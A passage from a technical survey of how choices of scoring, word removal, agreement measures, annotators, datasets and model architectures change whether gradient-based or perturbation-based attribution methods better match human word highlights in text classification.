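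Signed scores also depend more on the choice of class. With two classes, switching the class flips the sign of every derivative but not its size, so a signed ranking reverses while the unsigned plain gradient stays the same. Unsigned scores therefore avoid the mistake that probably explains the below-chance results for LIME in the study that introduced LIME-LLM. However, they cannot separate the reasons for a label from the reasons against it.

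Attanasio and colleagues wanted that separation. In the tweet that insults a boy, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion all give "boy" a negative score, which the researchers count in these methods' favour because the target is male. The plain gradient gives "boy" a score of 0.18. They write that the gradient's "all-positive contributions" for the sentence with "David" "do not provide useful insights".

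Their appendix states that they used Captum with its default parameters, so one of their main complaints about gradients resulted from a default setting. Turning it off would probably not have helped, because the signed mean of a plain gradient has no useful interpretation. Summed input × gradient would have been the natural gradient-based method to compare with SHAP, because its sign at least has the same meaning as SHAP's.

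The appendix may also explain the strange results for Integrated Gradients. Attanasio and colleagues write that they multiplied its gradients by the word embeddings. If they did this to scores that already included the standard formula's multiplication, the scores would no longer add up to the change in the output. With a zero baseline, each embedding value would be squared, so the sign of its contribution would depend only on the average gradient. That could be why every token in the tweet with several slurs got a negative score. But the wording could also describe a single, correct multiplication.

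### The number being explained

Studies also differ in which output they explain. Hase and colleagues take derivatives of a probability, while Wiegreffe and colleagues use the raw score of a class. For the plain gradient and Occlusion, explaining a probability or its logarithm gives the same ranking. Taking the logarithm multiplies all the derivatives by the same factor, and the word whose removal lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

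Explaining a model's raw scores can rank words differently from explaining its probabilities. Removing a word might leave the raw score for *positive* unchanged but raise the one for *negative*. The probability of *positive* then falls, so the word gets credit only if the probability is being explained. With Shapley values, the ranking can differ even between a probability and its logarithm, because they average a word's effect over many different contexts.

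### What replaces a removed word

Perturbation-based methods have no derivatives to aggregate, but they need a way to remove a word. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- Attention mask: the token stays in the text, but the other tokens can no longer take information from it.
- Mask token: a special token, which BERT knows from its pre-training, takes the word's place.
- Deletion: the text becomes shorter.
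- Zero vector: an embedding of all zeros takes the word's place.
- Marginalizing: a language model proposes words for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over them.

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI) and SST-2, with ten random starting points each. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. All five techniques removed the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger fall as a sign that the altered text was less like the classifier's training data.

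The attention mask and the mask token did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. Marginalizing was often more than 10 points worse than the best technique.

The result for marginalizing is hard to interpret. If a language model fills the gap in "The film is … dull" with "very", the text reads naturally, but the label *positive* is no longer right. Accuracy then drops because the meaning has changed, not because the input is unfamiliar. Accuracy is a more reasonable measure for the other four techniques, which add no new content.

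Hase and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar inputs undermine explanations. They imagine a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words and never saw the mask token in that training. Removing the only word leaves just the mask token, so every score depends on the classifier's output for that token, which the training data did not determine. A word with a 0.95 probability of being *positive* would score 0.05 if the mask token's probability happened to be 0.9, and 0.75 if it happened to be 0.2. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, but these scores partly reflect its random starting point.

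Unfamiliar inputs should affect some perturbation-based methods more than others. Occlusion removes one token at a time, about 4% of an average e-SNLI text, so most of the text stays intact. Shapley sampling and LIME evaluate many texts with half or more of the words missing. On e-SNLI with BERT, Occlusion matches human highlights better than the other two. But on the tweets it does worse than both, so unfamiliar inputs are at most one of several influences.

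Atanasova and colleagues do not make clear which filler they used for Occlusion. They write that they replace each token with "the value zero". This could mean an embedding of zeros, which did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, or token number zero, BERT's padding token.

Integrated Gradients, like perturbation, gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs. It takes gradients along a path from the baseline to the text, and almost every point on that path is a mixture of embeddings that no real text produces. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens as the baseline instead of the zero vectors that the method's inventors suggest, because zero vectors had done poorly in their own tests. The plain gradient and input × gradient avoid the problem because they run the classifier only on the original text.

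Hase and colleagues propose also training the classifier on a copy of every text in each batch, with most of the tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also almost erased the differences between the removal techniques. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy and faithfulness, not agreement with human highlights, so their results don't show how much a better filler would raise the MAP of Occlusion or SHAP.

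### The number of samples

The results of LIME and Shapley sampling also depend on how many altered texts they use. Hase and colleagues note that some methods need only one forward and backward pass through the network, while others need thousands. To make the comparison fair, they limited each method to a fixed number of passes, typically 1,000 per explanation. Under this limit, LIME was the best of the methods that score individual words, and it beat Integrated Gradients on both measures of faithfulness for all five datasets in their main results.

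Zaman and Belinkov ran LIME with 50 altered versions of each text, and it agreed with human highlights less than any other perturbation-based method did. An e-SNLI text has about 27 tokens. If each token counts as a feature, LIME has to estimate 28 numbers (one weight per token and a constant) from 50 outputs, so its estimates are very sensitive to noise. The two studies measure different things, but LIME's low agreement in Zaman and Belinkov's study could well be due to the small number of altered versions.

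In Shapley sampling, "dull" in "The film is not dull" contributes 0.40 or −0.40, depending on the order in which the words are added. Its exact Shapley value is zero, but an estimate from 25 random orders, the number used in Zaman and Belinkov's study, has a standard error of 0.08. The scores of "film", "is" and "The" lie between −0.01 and 0.02, so this noise puts "dull" above all three in about a third of runs and below all three in half of them.

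If an annotator marked "not" and "dull", the average precision would be 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, compared with 0.75 for the exact values. In this example, noise raises the average precision slightly, to about 0.82 over many runs. Noise should usually lower it, because it moves words that the exact scores rank correctly out of order.

### Pieces of words and groups of words

When the tokenizer splits a word, researchers must decide whether to score the pieces or the whole word. Attanasio and colleagues score the pieces. They argue that averaging the pieces' scores would assume that the classifier treats a word as one unit, and they see no clear evidence that it does.

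The tweet about the boy shows how scoring word pieces instead of whole words can change the result, because the tokenizer splits the insult in two. Erasing the first piece lowers the probability of misogyny by 0.2 percentage points, and erasing the second lowers it by 35.6. SHAP gives the first piece 0.52 and the second 0.28, so it seems to pick the wrong token, while Sampling-and-Occlusion gives them 0.03 and 0.51. But an annotator would mark the whole word, and when the scores of the two pieces are averaged, SHAP no longer appears to be wrong. SHAP, Sampling-and-Occlusion and the plain gradient then all rank the insult first, with scores of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.26. Integrated Gradients still ranks it second, behind "You".

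Summing the scores of a word's pieces instead of averaging them would favour words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, especially with unsigned scores, where every piece adds to the total. Such words are usually rare and specific, and annotators may mark them more often than common ones. A study could therefore raise its agreement scores just by summing.

Partition SHAP also groups tokens, but it does so before scoring them. It builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens, then divides the credit first between groups and then within them. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its output only when all three words of "two thumbs up" are present. The exact Shapley value of each word is one third. If the tree joins "two" and "thumbs" first, Partition SHAP gives one half to "up" and one quarter to each of the other two words.

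Suppose another word, which the annotator did not mark, scores 0.30. Exact Shapley values rank all three words of the phrase above it, for an average precision of 1. Partition SHAP ranks it below "up" but above the other two words of the phrase, which lowers the average precision to 0.81.

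## How the scoring of agreement changes the result

Researchers can start from the same classifier and the same word scores and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on how they measure agreement with people. Suppose a text has six words, A to F, and annotators highlight A and B. Method G ranks the words C, A, B, D, E, F, and method P ranks them A, C, D, E, B, F. The highlighted words are at ranks 2 and 3 for G and at ranks 1 and 5 for P, so the average precisions are

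$$\mathrm{AP}_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 0.58, \qquad \mathrm{AP}_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{5}\right) = 0.70.$$

P does better by this measure. But if the researcher selects the top three words instead, G's selection contains both highlighted words and P's contains only one of them, A.

| Measure | G | P |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.70 |
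| F1 of the top word | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| F1 of the top two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 of the top three | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Average precision and the area under the ROC curve both use the whole ranking, but here average precision is higher for P and the ROC area is higher for G. Average precision depends most on the first few ranks, and P ranks A first. The ROC area gives equal weight to every pair of a highlighted and an unhighlighted word. G puts six of the eight pairs in the right order and P only five, because P ranks three unhighlighted words above B.

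Real methods show some of this pattern. In the e-SNLI results of Kamp and colleagues, perturbation-based methods did better at small values of $k$, so a study that selects only one or two words is more likely to favour them. MAP also gives the first ranks a lot of weight, which should help perturbation-based methods if it helps either kind. The measure is therefore unlikely to explain the large lead of gradient-based methods in MAP on e-SNLI.

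### ERASER's measures and its comparison of methods

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human highlights and proposed three measures of agreement that many later studies use. Two are token-level F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The third, IOU F1, is calculated from matching spans of text instead of single tokens. A selected span counts as a match if its intersection-over-union with a highlighted span is above 0.5.

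If people highlight "a complete waste of time" and a method selects only "waste" and "time", each selected span covers one word of five, too little to count as a match. IOU F1 is therefore 0, while token-level F1 is 0.57. IOU F1 thus favours methods that select runs of neighbouring words. Other papers use the name differently. Talukdar and colleagues, for example, compute IOU-F1 as the plain overlap between all selected and all highlighted words in a post.

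Results in ERASER show that the choice between the two F1 scores can reverse a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that first selects words and then classifies the text from those words alone. On Movie Reviews, the version trained with human highlights had a higher IOU F1 than the version trained without them (0.124 versus 0.012) but a lower token-level F1 (0.285 versus 0.322). These models don't use attribution methods, but both measures score the same selected words, so the reversal comes from the measure alone.

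For word scores, DeYoung and colleagues reported only the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows the results for classifiers that combine BERT with an LSTM.

| Dataset | Task | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Sentiment | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
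| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The gradient does better than LIME on three datasets and worse on two. On CoS-E both methods do worse than random scores, so the gradient's lead there means little. On the other two datasets, which contain very long documents, both methods perform at about chance level.

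On e-SNLI, LIME leads by 0.097, whereas in the study by Atanasova and colleagues it was 0.150 behind the plain gradient. The choice of measure can't explain this reversal, because the area under the precision-recall curve and average precision are nearly the same. The cause must be the classifiers, the data preparation or the settings of the two methods.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applied all three ERASER agreement measures to eight attribution methods, using one classifier on Movie Reviews. Partition SHAP came first on every measure, with an IOU F1 of 0.206, a token-level F1 of 0.316 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.290. Input × gradient came last on both F1 scores but third on area.

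In this study, the measure changes the order only among the seven methods below SHAP, which are almost tied. From second to eighth place, they differ by only 0.005 in token-level F1 and 0.011 in area. Their areas, 0.245 to 0.256, are slightly below the chance level of 0.259 that DeYoung and colleagues found on this dataset. If the same chance level applies, only SHAP does better than random scores, and the order of the others is probably noise.

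### Deciding how many words to select

Many studies set $k$ to the average number of highlighted words in the dataset. In *Learning to Explain*, for example, Mihaila (2026) used 3 for film-review sentences, 9 for hate speech and 15 for ungrammatical sentences. The average can be far from the number highlighted in an individual text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that annotators of e-SNLI highlighted almost 40% of the words when the first sentence implied the second, but only 16% when the two were unrelated in this sense. For a 21-word pair, that is about eight words versus three.

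With $k = 5$, a method that ranked every highlighted word above the rest would reach an F1 of only 0.77 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. This limit is the same for all methods with a fixed $k$, but not for one that can vary how many words it selects. Mihaila proposes such a method, a small network that learns from human highlights to turn BERT's attention weights into word scores. It beat thirteen others, all with a fixed $k$, by 0.05 to 0.11 in F1. Part of that lead may come from being able to select more or fewer than $k$ words.

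The ferret library of Attanasio and colleagues also leaves out words with negative scores, so a signed method can select fewer than $k$ words, while an unsigned one always selects $k$. Suppose $k$ is 4 and an annotator marked two words, which both methods rank first. If only those two words have positive signed scores, the signed method gets an F1 of 1. The unsigned method also selects two unmarked words and gets 0.67. This rule tends to favour perturbation-based methods on texts with few highlights. On texts with many highlights, it can lower their scores because they may select too few words.

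Selecting words by a threshold can limit the overlap or make it independent of the ranking. Talukdar and colleagues set negative scores to zero, then selected all words at or above the median score. For example, a post might have 20 words, four of them highlighted. If at least ten words have different positive scores, the rule selects ten, so even a perfect ranking has an overlap of only 4/10. If eleven or more scores are negative, the median becomes zero and the rule selects the entire post, so the overlap is 4/20 regardless of the ranking. This may be why Integrated Gradients leads SHAP by much less in overlap than in area.

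The share of tokens that a fixed threshold selects depends on the length of the text. Kamp and colleagues criticize a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues for counting every token with a score above 0.1 as important, because scores tend to be smaller in longer texts. If the absolute scores in a text sum to 1, the average is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.05 for twenty, so the same threshold could select most of a short text and almost nothing in a long one.

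Even rounding the scores can change how much explanations agree. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained the same French news classifier 100 times and explained each version with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Sorting the word scores into four levels of importance made the 100 explanations more alike when they compared only the top word, but less alike when they compared all words. They tested only one attribution method, so it's unclear whether rounding would favour gradients or perturbation.

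### Which label and which texts

Many studies explain the label that the classifier predicted, although annotators give reasons for the correct label. The two labels differ only for texts that the classifier gets wrong, and the choice between them affects signed scores more than unsigned ones. Explaining the correct label should therefore improve agreement with human highlights for signed methods, which include nearly all perturbation-based ones.

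The size of this effect depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, BERT's F1 was 0.89 on e-SNLI and 0.78 on the tweets, so it misclassified roughly 11% and 22% of the texts. If explaining the predicted label lowered a method's average precision by 0.3 on those texts, its MAP would fall by about 0.03 on e-SNLI and 0.07 on the tweets. The gradient methods' lead on e-SNLI is larger than 0.03, even though the rule used there should favour perturbation methods. On the tweets, the plain gradient was only 0.010 ahead of Shapley sampling, so the choice of label could easily change which of the two ranks higher.

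None of the studies cited here changes only the label. Zaman and Belinkov came closest when they explained the loss, which depends on the correct label, instead of the output for the predicted label. Occlusion's MAP fell by 0.071. If about a tenth of the texts were misclassified, the change of label could cause this fall only if Occlusion's average precision on those texts dropped by about 0.7, which is more than its overall MAP of 0.547. Most of the fall must have another cause, such as the difference between the loss and the output.

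Mihaila avoids the problem by leaving out misclassified texts, while Atanasova and colleagues average over all texts. Leaving out misclassified texts should help signed methods if the study explains the predicted label. It also limits the conclusions to cases where the classifier was right, although developers often want explanations for its mistakes. None of the studies cited here reports rankings both with and without the misclassified texts.

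### Pieces of words, markers and punctuation

When a tokenizer splits a highlighted word, Mihaila and the ferret library count each piece as highlighted, so a word split into three has three times the weight of an unsplit word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, instead give each word the highest score among its pieces. In the tweet that insults a boy, this rule would raise SHAP's score for the insult from an average of 0.40 to 0.52, and Sampling-and-Occlusion's from 0.27 to 0.51. The rule favours methods that concentrate a word's credit on one piece, and both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can do this.

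BERT also adds special markers at the start of a text and at the end of each sentence. Annotators never see these markers, so if they stay in the ranking, scoring them highly can only lower a method's agreement. One marker at the top of G's ranking would lower its average precision from 0.58 to 0.42. Gradient-based methods automatically score every marker, while perturbation-based methods score them only if the software removes them like ordinary tokens. Keeping the markers is therefore more likely to hurt gradient-based methods.

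Excluding punctuation would help Integrated Gradients and input × gradient most on e-SNLI, but the gain is probably modest, because punctuation fills on average only about 0.4 of their top four places per text. None of the studies cited here measures how much the ranking of methods depends on how word pieces, markers and punctuation are handled.

### Merging several annotators

When several people mark the same text, researchers can count a word as highlighted if anyone marked it, if a majority did, or if everyone did. This choice can greatly change the human reference. For Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with their majority vote and found a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. The high recall suggests that a word counted only if both annotators marked it. If the two marked about the same number of words, the set marked by at least one of them was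 almost twice as large as the set marked by both.

In the six-word example, suppose one annotator marked A and B and the other marked only A. If a word needs one vote to count, G's F1 for the top three words is 0.80 and P's is 0.40. If it needs both votes, only A counts and both methods get 0.50. Requiring more votes favours methods that rank the most obvious word first, while requiring fewer favours methods that find more of the evidence.

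In Jeyaraj and Delany's results for gender stereotypes, SHAP lost its narrow lead over Integrated Gradients when only words that all three annotators marked counted. This is the best evidence in the studies cited here that the rule for merging annotators' highlights can reverse the order of a gradient-based and a perturbation-based method.

Graded merging scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it. This keeps more information, but many words tie if there are only three annotators, as in the study by Kamp and colleagues. Bogaert and colleagues had 41 or 42 people mark words in each of ten texts as slightly important, important or very important, which gives a much finer ranking. When only the most important word was considered, agreement fell less among these people than among the 100 classifiers. A measure that focuses on the top of the human ranking may therefore use its most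 reliable part.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how high any method can score. Mihaila reports agreement coefficients of 0.84 for film-review sentences and 0.46 for HateXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Noisy highlights usually shrink the differences between methods, so when methods score similarly on HateXplain, the real difference may be larger than the measured one.

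### Incomplete and redundant highlights

Highlights may be enough to justify a label without including all the evidence for it. Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this on six datasets by giving classifiers either only the highlighted words, $x_H$, or the text without them, $x_{-H}$. With $p$ as the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, they computed

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x_H)\big), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x_{-H})\big).$$

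Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone support the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them takes away most of that support. With RoBERTa, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, so the classifiers often stayed fairly confident without the highlighted words. This can reflect a classifier's bias toward one label, but some highlights were incomplete. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. An attribution method that ranks the unmarked attack highly loses precision, even though that attack is real evidence.

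Incomplete highlights lower the scores of methods that find all the evidence, and they also lower the score expected by chance. On Movie Reviews, random attributions score 0.259 in ERASER but 0.079 in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, probably because DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in ERASER's test reviews, while the original annotators had marked only some of it. The gradient scores higher than LIME with both sets of highlights, so completeness does not seem to determine which of these two methods does better on film reviews.

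The e-SNLI highlights are less certain to be complete, although DeYoung and colleagues and Carton and colleagues both treat them as complete. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) quotes guidelines that accepted an explanation for neutral and contradictory pairs "if at least one element is stated". Annotators had to write the explanation with the words they highlighted, so they may not have highlighted every relevant word.

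Carton and colleagues also deleted random shares of the highlighted words to see how the words work together. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness falls fast, the words are redundant, because a few of them work as well as all of them. The opposite pattern means that the words depend on each other. The highlighted words were mostly redundant in film reviews and mostly dependent on each other in e-SNLI.

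This difference may explain why Atanasova and colleagues found Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, to be the best perturbation-based method on e-SNLI and the worst on Movie Reviews.

### Instructions to annotators

Chiang and Lee tested how the instructions given to annotators affect agreement, keeping the classifier and word scores fixed. They collected highlights for 100 film-review sentences under seven different instructions, with three annotators per sentence. For each sentence, they set $k$ to the annotators' average number of highlighted words. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and kept the result for the best-matching annotator.

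The table shows three of the instructions. One was to highlight words that support the sentiment, another was to highlight words whose removal would lower the annotator's confidence, and the third included examples of long highlighted phrases.

| | Words that support the sentiment | Words whose removal matters | Examples of long phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words highlighted | 36% | 21% | 45% |
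| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients moves from last to first among the gradient-based methods when annotators are asked to think about removing words, while the plain gradient hardly changes. Occlusion also does relatively well under that instruction, which resembles its procedure, but it still scores well below the gradient-based methods. Under all seven instructions, every gradient-based method agrees with people better than Occlusion and LIME do.

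On common-sense questions from CoS-E, the instructions changed whether Integrated Gradients or Occlusion scored higher, but only by 0.01. The plain gradient was at least 0.25 ahead of both throughout. The classifier answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, so these results deserve less weight.

The experiment is also evidence that gradients match highlights better than LIME not only because their scores have no sign. Chiang and Lee used the absolute values of LIME's weights, so neither method's scores had a sign, and LIME still did clearly worse than the plain gradient on both datasets.

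## How the task, the texts and the model change the result

Kamp and colleagues blamed the conflict between the 2020 and 2022 studies partly on differences in task, data and model. Comparing those two studies cannot test this explanation, because almost everything else about them differs too. Better evidence comes from studies that ran the same attribution methods on several datasets or several classifiers.

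### The share of highlighted words

Annotators highlight a larger share of the words in some datasets than in others, which changes how well random scores match the highlights. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, random scores reach a MAP of 0.297 on e-SNLI, 0.079 on Movie Reviews and 0.573 on the tweets. A method can therefore beat chance by at most 0.427 on the tweets, but by up to 0.921 on the reviews.

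The table compares input × gradient (with the L2 norm) and the best perturbation-based method for BERT. The last two columns adjust for chance in different ways. One divides the difference between the two methods' scores by the difference between a perfect score and chance, and the other divides input × gradient's gain over chance by the perturbation-based method's gain over chance.

| Dataset | Input × gradient | Best perturbation-based method | Gap | Gap as a share of the room above chance | Ratio of the gains over chance |
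|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.624 | 0.537 (Occlusion) | 0.087 | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.193 | 0.168 (Shapley sampling) | 0.025 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| Tweets | 0.774 | 0.745 (LIME) | 0.029 | 0.07 | 1.17 |

The raw gap is about the same on the reviews and the tweets. As a share of the range between chance and a perfect score, the gap is more than twice as large on the tweets, but the ratio of the two methods' gains over chance is larger on the reviews. Neither conversion is clearly right, so it is unclear whether gradients' advantage is larger on the reviews or the tweets. Only e-SNLI stands out on all three scales.

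Chance levels cannot explain a reversal in which method has the higher MAP, though. Both methods have the same chance level within a dataset, so correcting for it changes the size of the lead but never which method leads.

### Repeated and combined evidence

How the pieces of evidence in a text combine probably matters more. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether each of two words is present (1) or missing (0), and suppose the text contains both. The table shows each word's score for three simple classifiers, with a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients.

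| Evidence | Output | Occlusion and input × gradient | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are necessary | $x_1 x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either word is enough | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The first word decides | $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

A contradiction between two sentences is like the case in the first row. If one sentence contains "holds a stick" and the other contains "empty-handed", deleting either phrase removes the contradiction, so Occlusion gives each phrase full credit.

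A long film review repeats its praise or criticism, so it is closer to the second row. If any one of ten words is enough for the label, Occlusion gives all ten a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant word like "the". Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each word 0.1. LIME's result depends on how it samples. If it blanks out each word with probability one half, it gives each of the ten words only about 0.002, because the other nine are rarely all missing at once.

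The results for BERT on Movie Reviews follow the order this would suggest, with Shapley sampling first, LIME second and Occlusion last. Occlusion scores 0.091 on the trained BERT and 0.084 on a BERT with random weights, so training barely increased Occlusion's agreement with human highlights.

In the table, however, occlusion gives the same scores as input × gradient, and Shapley values give the same scores as Integrated Gradients, so the scores do not separate gradient-based methods from perturbation-based ones. Redundant evidence should therefore hurt one method of each kind. This reasoning does not cover gradients with the L2 norm, which did best on the reviews, because that method does not estimate the effect of removing a word.

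Perturbation can work very well on long reviews if it removes many words at once. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports the share of tokens one must remove, starting with the highest-scored, before a classifier changes its prediction. For BERT on film reviews, the average was 10% with a sampling version of SHAP, 39% with Integrated Gradients, 46% with the plain gradient and 58% with random scores. On short financial headlines, all four figures were between 60% and 72%. This test measures faithfulness, and it suits SHAP, which also works by removing tokens.

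Long texts cause another problem for BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens. The reviews in the study by Atanasova and colleagues average 835 tokens. Unless the researchers split the reviews, the input to BERT left out the end of many of them, and no attribution method could have found the highlights there.

### Sentence pairs, sentiment and hate speech

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, used Kendall's tau to compare how attribution methods rank the tokens of a text. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBERT, the tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.29 on film-review sentences, 0.14 to 0.18 on three datasets of sentence pairs, and 0.11 on whole film reviews.

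These two methods agree even less on long reviews than on sentence pairs, where Neely and colleagues stress the low agreement. Sampling noise may contribute, since LIME used only 1,000 altered texts for reviews of up to 240 tokens. The study includes no human highlights, so it can't show which method would match them better. It does show that the two methods rank words differently enough that changing the dataset could favour one or the other.

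A task can also require words that annotators have no reason to mark. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) studied classifiers that predict the sentiment toward one aspect of a product or restaurant. A review may praise a restaurant's location and complain about its service, so the classifier needs the word "service" as well as the complaint, but the annotators had marked only the words that express the sentiment.

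Wagner and Foster trained BERT twelve times and compared input × gradient, aggregated with the L2 norm, with LIME. When each method selected a fixed share of the tokens, neither did much better than selecting every token, which gives an F1 of 0.61. When each method instead selected the number of tokens that gave the best F1 for each sentence, input × gradient averaged 0.81 and LIME 0.84. These scores are higher than either method would reach in practice, because choosing the best number requires the human highlights. But this advantage applied to both methods, and LIME's worst result over the twelve classifiers (0.839) was better than the best result for input × gradient (0.826).

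Wagner and Foster's result is good evidence for a perturbation-based method. They avoided two of LIME's usual handicaps by using 10,000 altered texts per explanation and taking the absolute values of its weights, so neither method had signed scores. Chiang and Lee also used absolute values, but in their study LIME did much worse than gradients on ordinary film-review sentences. The task may explain part of the difference. Wagner and Foster found that both methods selected words that people had not highlighted, such as "food" and "service", but input × gradient did so more often. It may have matched the highlights less well because it selected words that the classifier needed.

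Hate speech plausibly fits the third row in the table of simple classifiers, because a single slur can decide the label. Both kinds of method should then rank the slur first, so these texts don't obviously favour either. But annotators highlighted nine words on average in the HateXplain posts that Mihaila used, so most of the agreement score depends on how a method ranks the other words.

Two studies of hate speech also disagree, although both used BERT. Jeyaraj and Delany found that SHAP agreed with human highlights better than Integrated Gradients did, while Talukdar and colleagues found the opposite. The task alone therefore does not predict which method will match human highlights better.

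### A reversal between English and Hinglish posts

The clearest reversal within one study is in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. Qureshi and colleagues used HateXplain and BullySent, which contains about 6,500 Indian social media posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They selected either the k highest-scoring words or all words scoring above a threshold. The table shows the token-level F1 against human highlights.

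| Method | HateXplain, top-k | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, top-k | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Input × gradient | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients has twice LIME's F1 on the English posts, but LIME has almost twice the F1 of Integrated Gradients on the Hinglish posts. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that perturbation captures Hinglish cues better. That may be true, but the experiment cannot show it because other things changed along with the language.

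Each attribution method explained a different classifier. Qureshi and colleagues trained each classifier with a penalty for differences between the human highlights and one method's scores, then tested that method on the same classifier. The F1 therefore depends partly on how well the training could push a method's scores toward the highlights, which may have worked for some methods and not for others. The penalty can change the classifier only if the software can differentiate the attribution scores with respect to the classifier's weights. Ordinary LIME software returns plain numbers that cannot be differentiated in this way, so the penalty had no effect for LIME unless the researchers rewrote the software.

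The classifiers also had different encoders, the part of the network that turns text into internal representations. Qureshi and colleagues used RoBERTa for English and XLM-R, a multilingual relative, for Hinglish. A third method that uses the network's internals, based on attention weights, fell from 0.58 on HateXplain to 0.21 on BullySent (with top-k). All three such methods therefore did worse on BullySent, and only LIME did better. One possible reason is that the tokenizer splits Hinglish words into many pieces. The researchers had to merge the scores of these pieces for the other methods, whereas LIME scores whole words directly.

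LIME also used only 128 altered texts per explanation and could select at most seven words, while the other methods could select up to 25. The seven-word limit should lower LIME's score when the highlights are long, and Qureshi and colleagues made them longer by counting every word that any annotator had marked. But the limit cannot fully explain LIME's F1 of 0.19 on HateXplain. If a post had 15 highlighted words and LIME selected seven of them and no others, its F1 would be 0.64. Ordinary LIME also scored below chance on HateXplain in the study that introduced LIME-LLM, so researchers may have set it up incorrectly.

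LIME also loses its lead on BullySent when the measure is intersection-over-union with a threshold, where it scores 0.11 against 0.12 for Integrated Gradients. That 0.11 is hard to reconcile with LIME's F1 of 0.34. For a single text, an F1 of 0.34 corresponds to an intersection-over-union of 0.20, and if both measures are averaged over the same texts, the average intersection-over-union can't be lower than that. The researchers must have averaged the two measures differently, or one number is wrong.

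Ten participants in the study of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English found Integrated Gradients the most plausible. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that language determines which kind of method works better.

### Three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues isolate the model's effect better by running the same methods on BERT, a CNN and an LSTM, with the same texts and highlights. The table shows the MAP for the CNN and the LSTM, using the L2 norm for the two gradient-based methods.

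| Dataset and classifier | Plain gradient | Input × gradient | Occlusion | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, CNN | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.487 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| e-SNLI, LSTM | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.396 | 0.429 |
| Movie Reviews, CNN | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Movie Reviews, LSTM | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Tweets, CNN | 0.815 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.737 |
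| Tweets, LSTM | 0.710 | 0.697 | 0.694 | 0.605 | 0.638 |

On e-SNLI, both gradient-based methods beat all three perturbation-based ones on every architecture. The ranking within each kind still depends on the architecture. For example, occlusion is the best perturbation-based method on BERT and the CNN but the worst on the LSTM.

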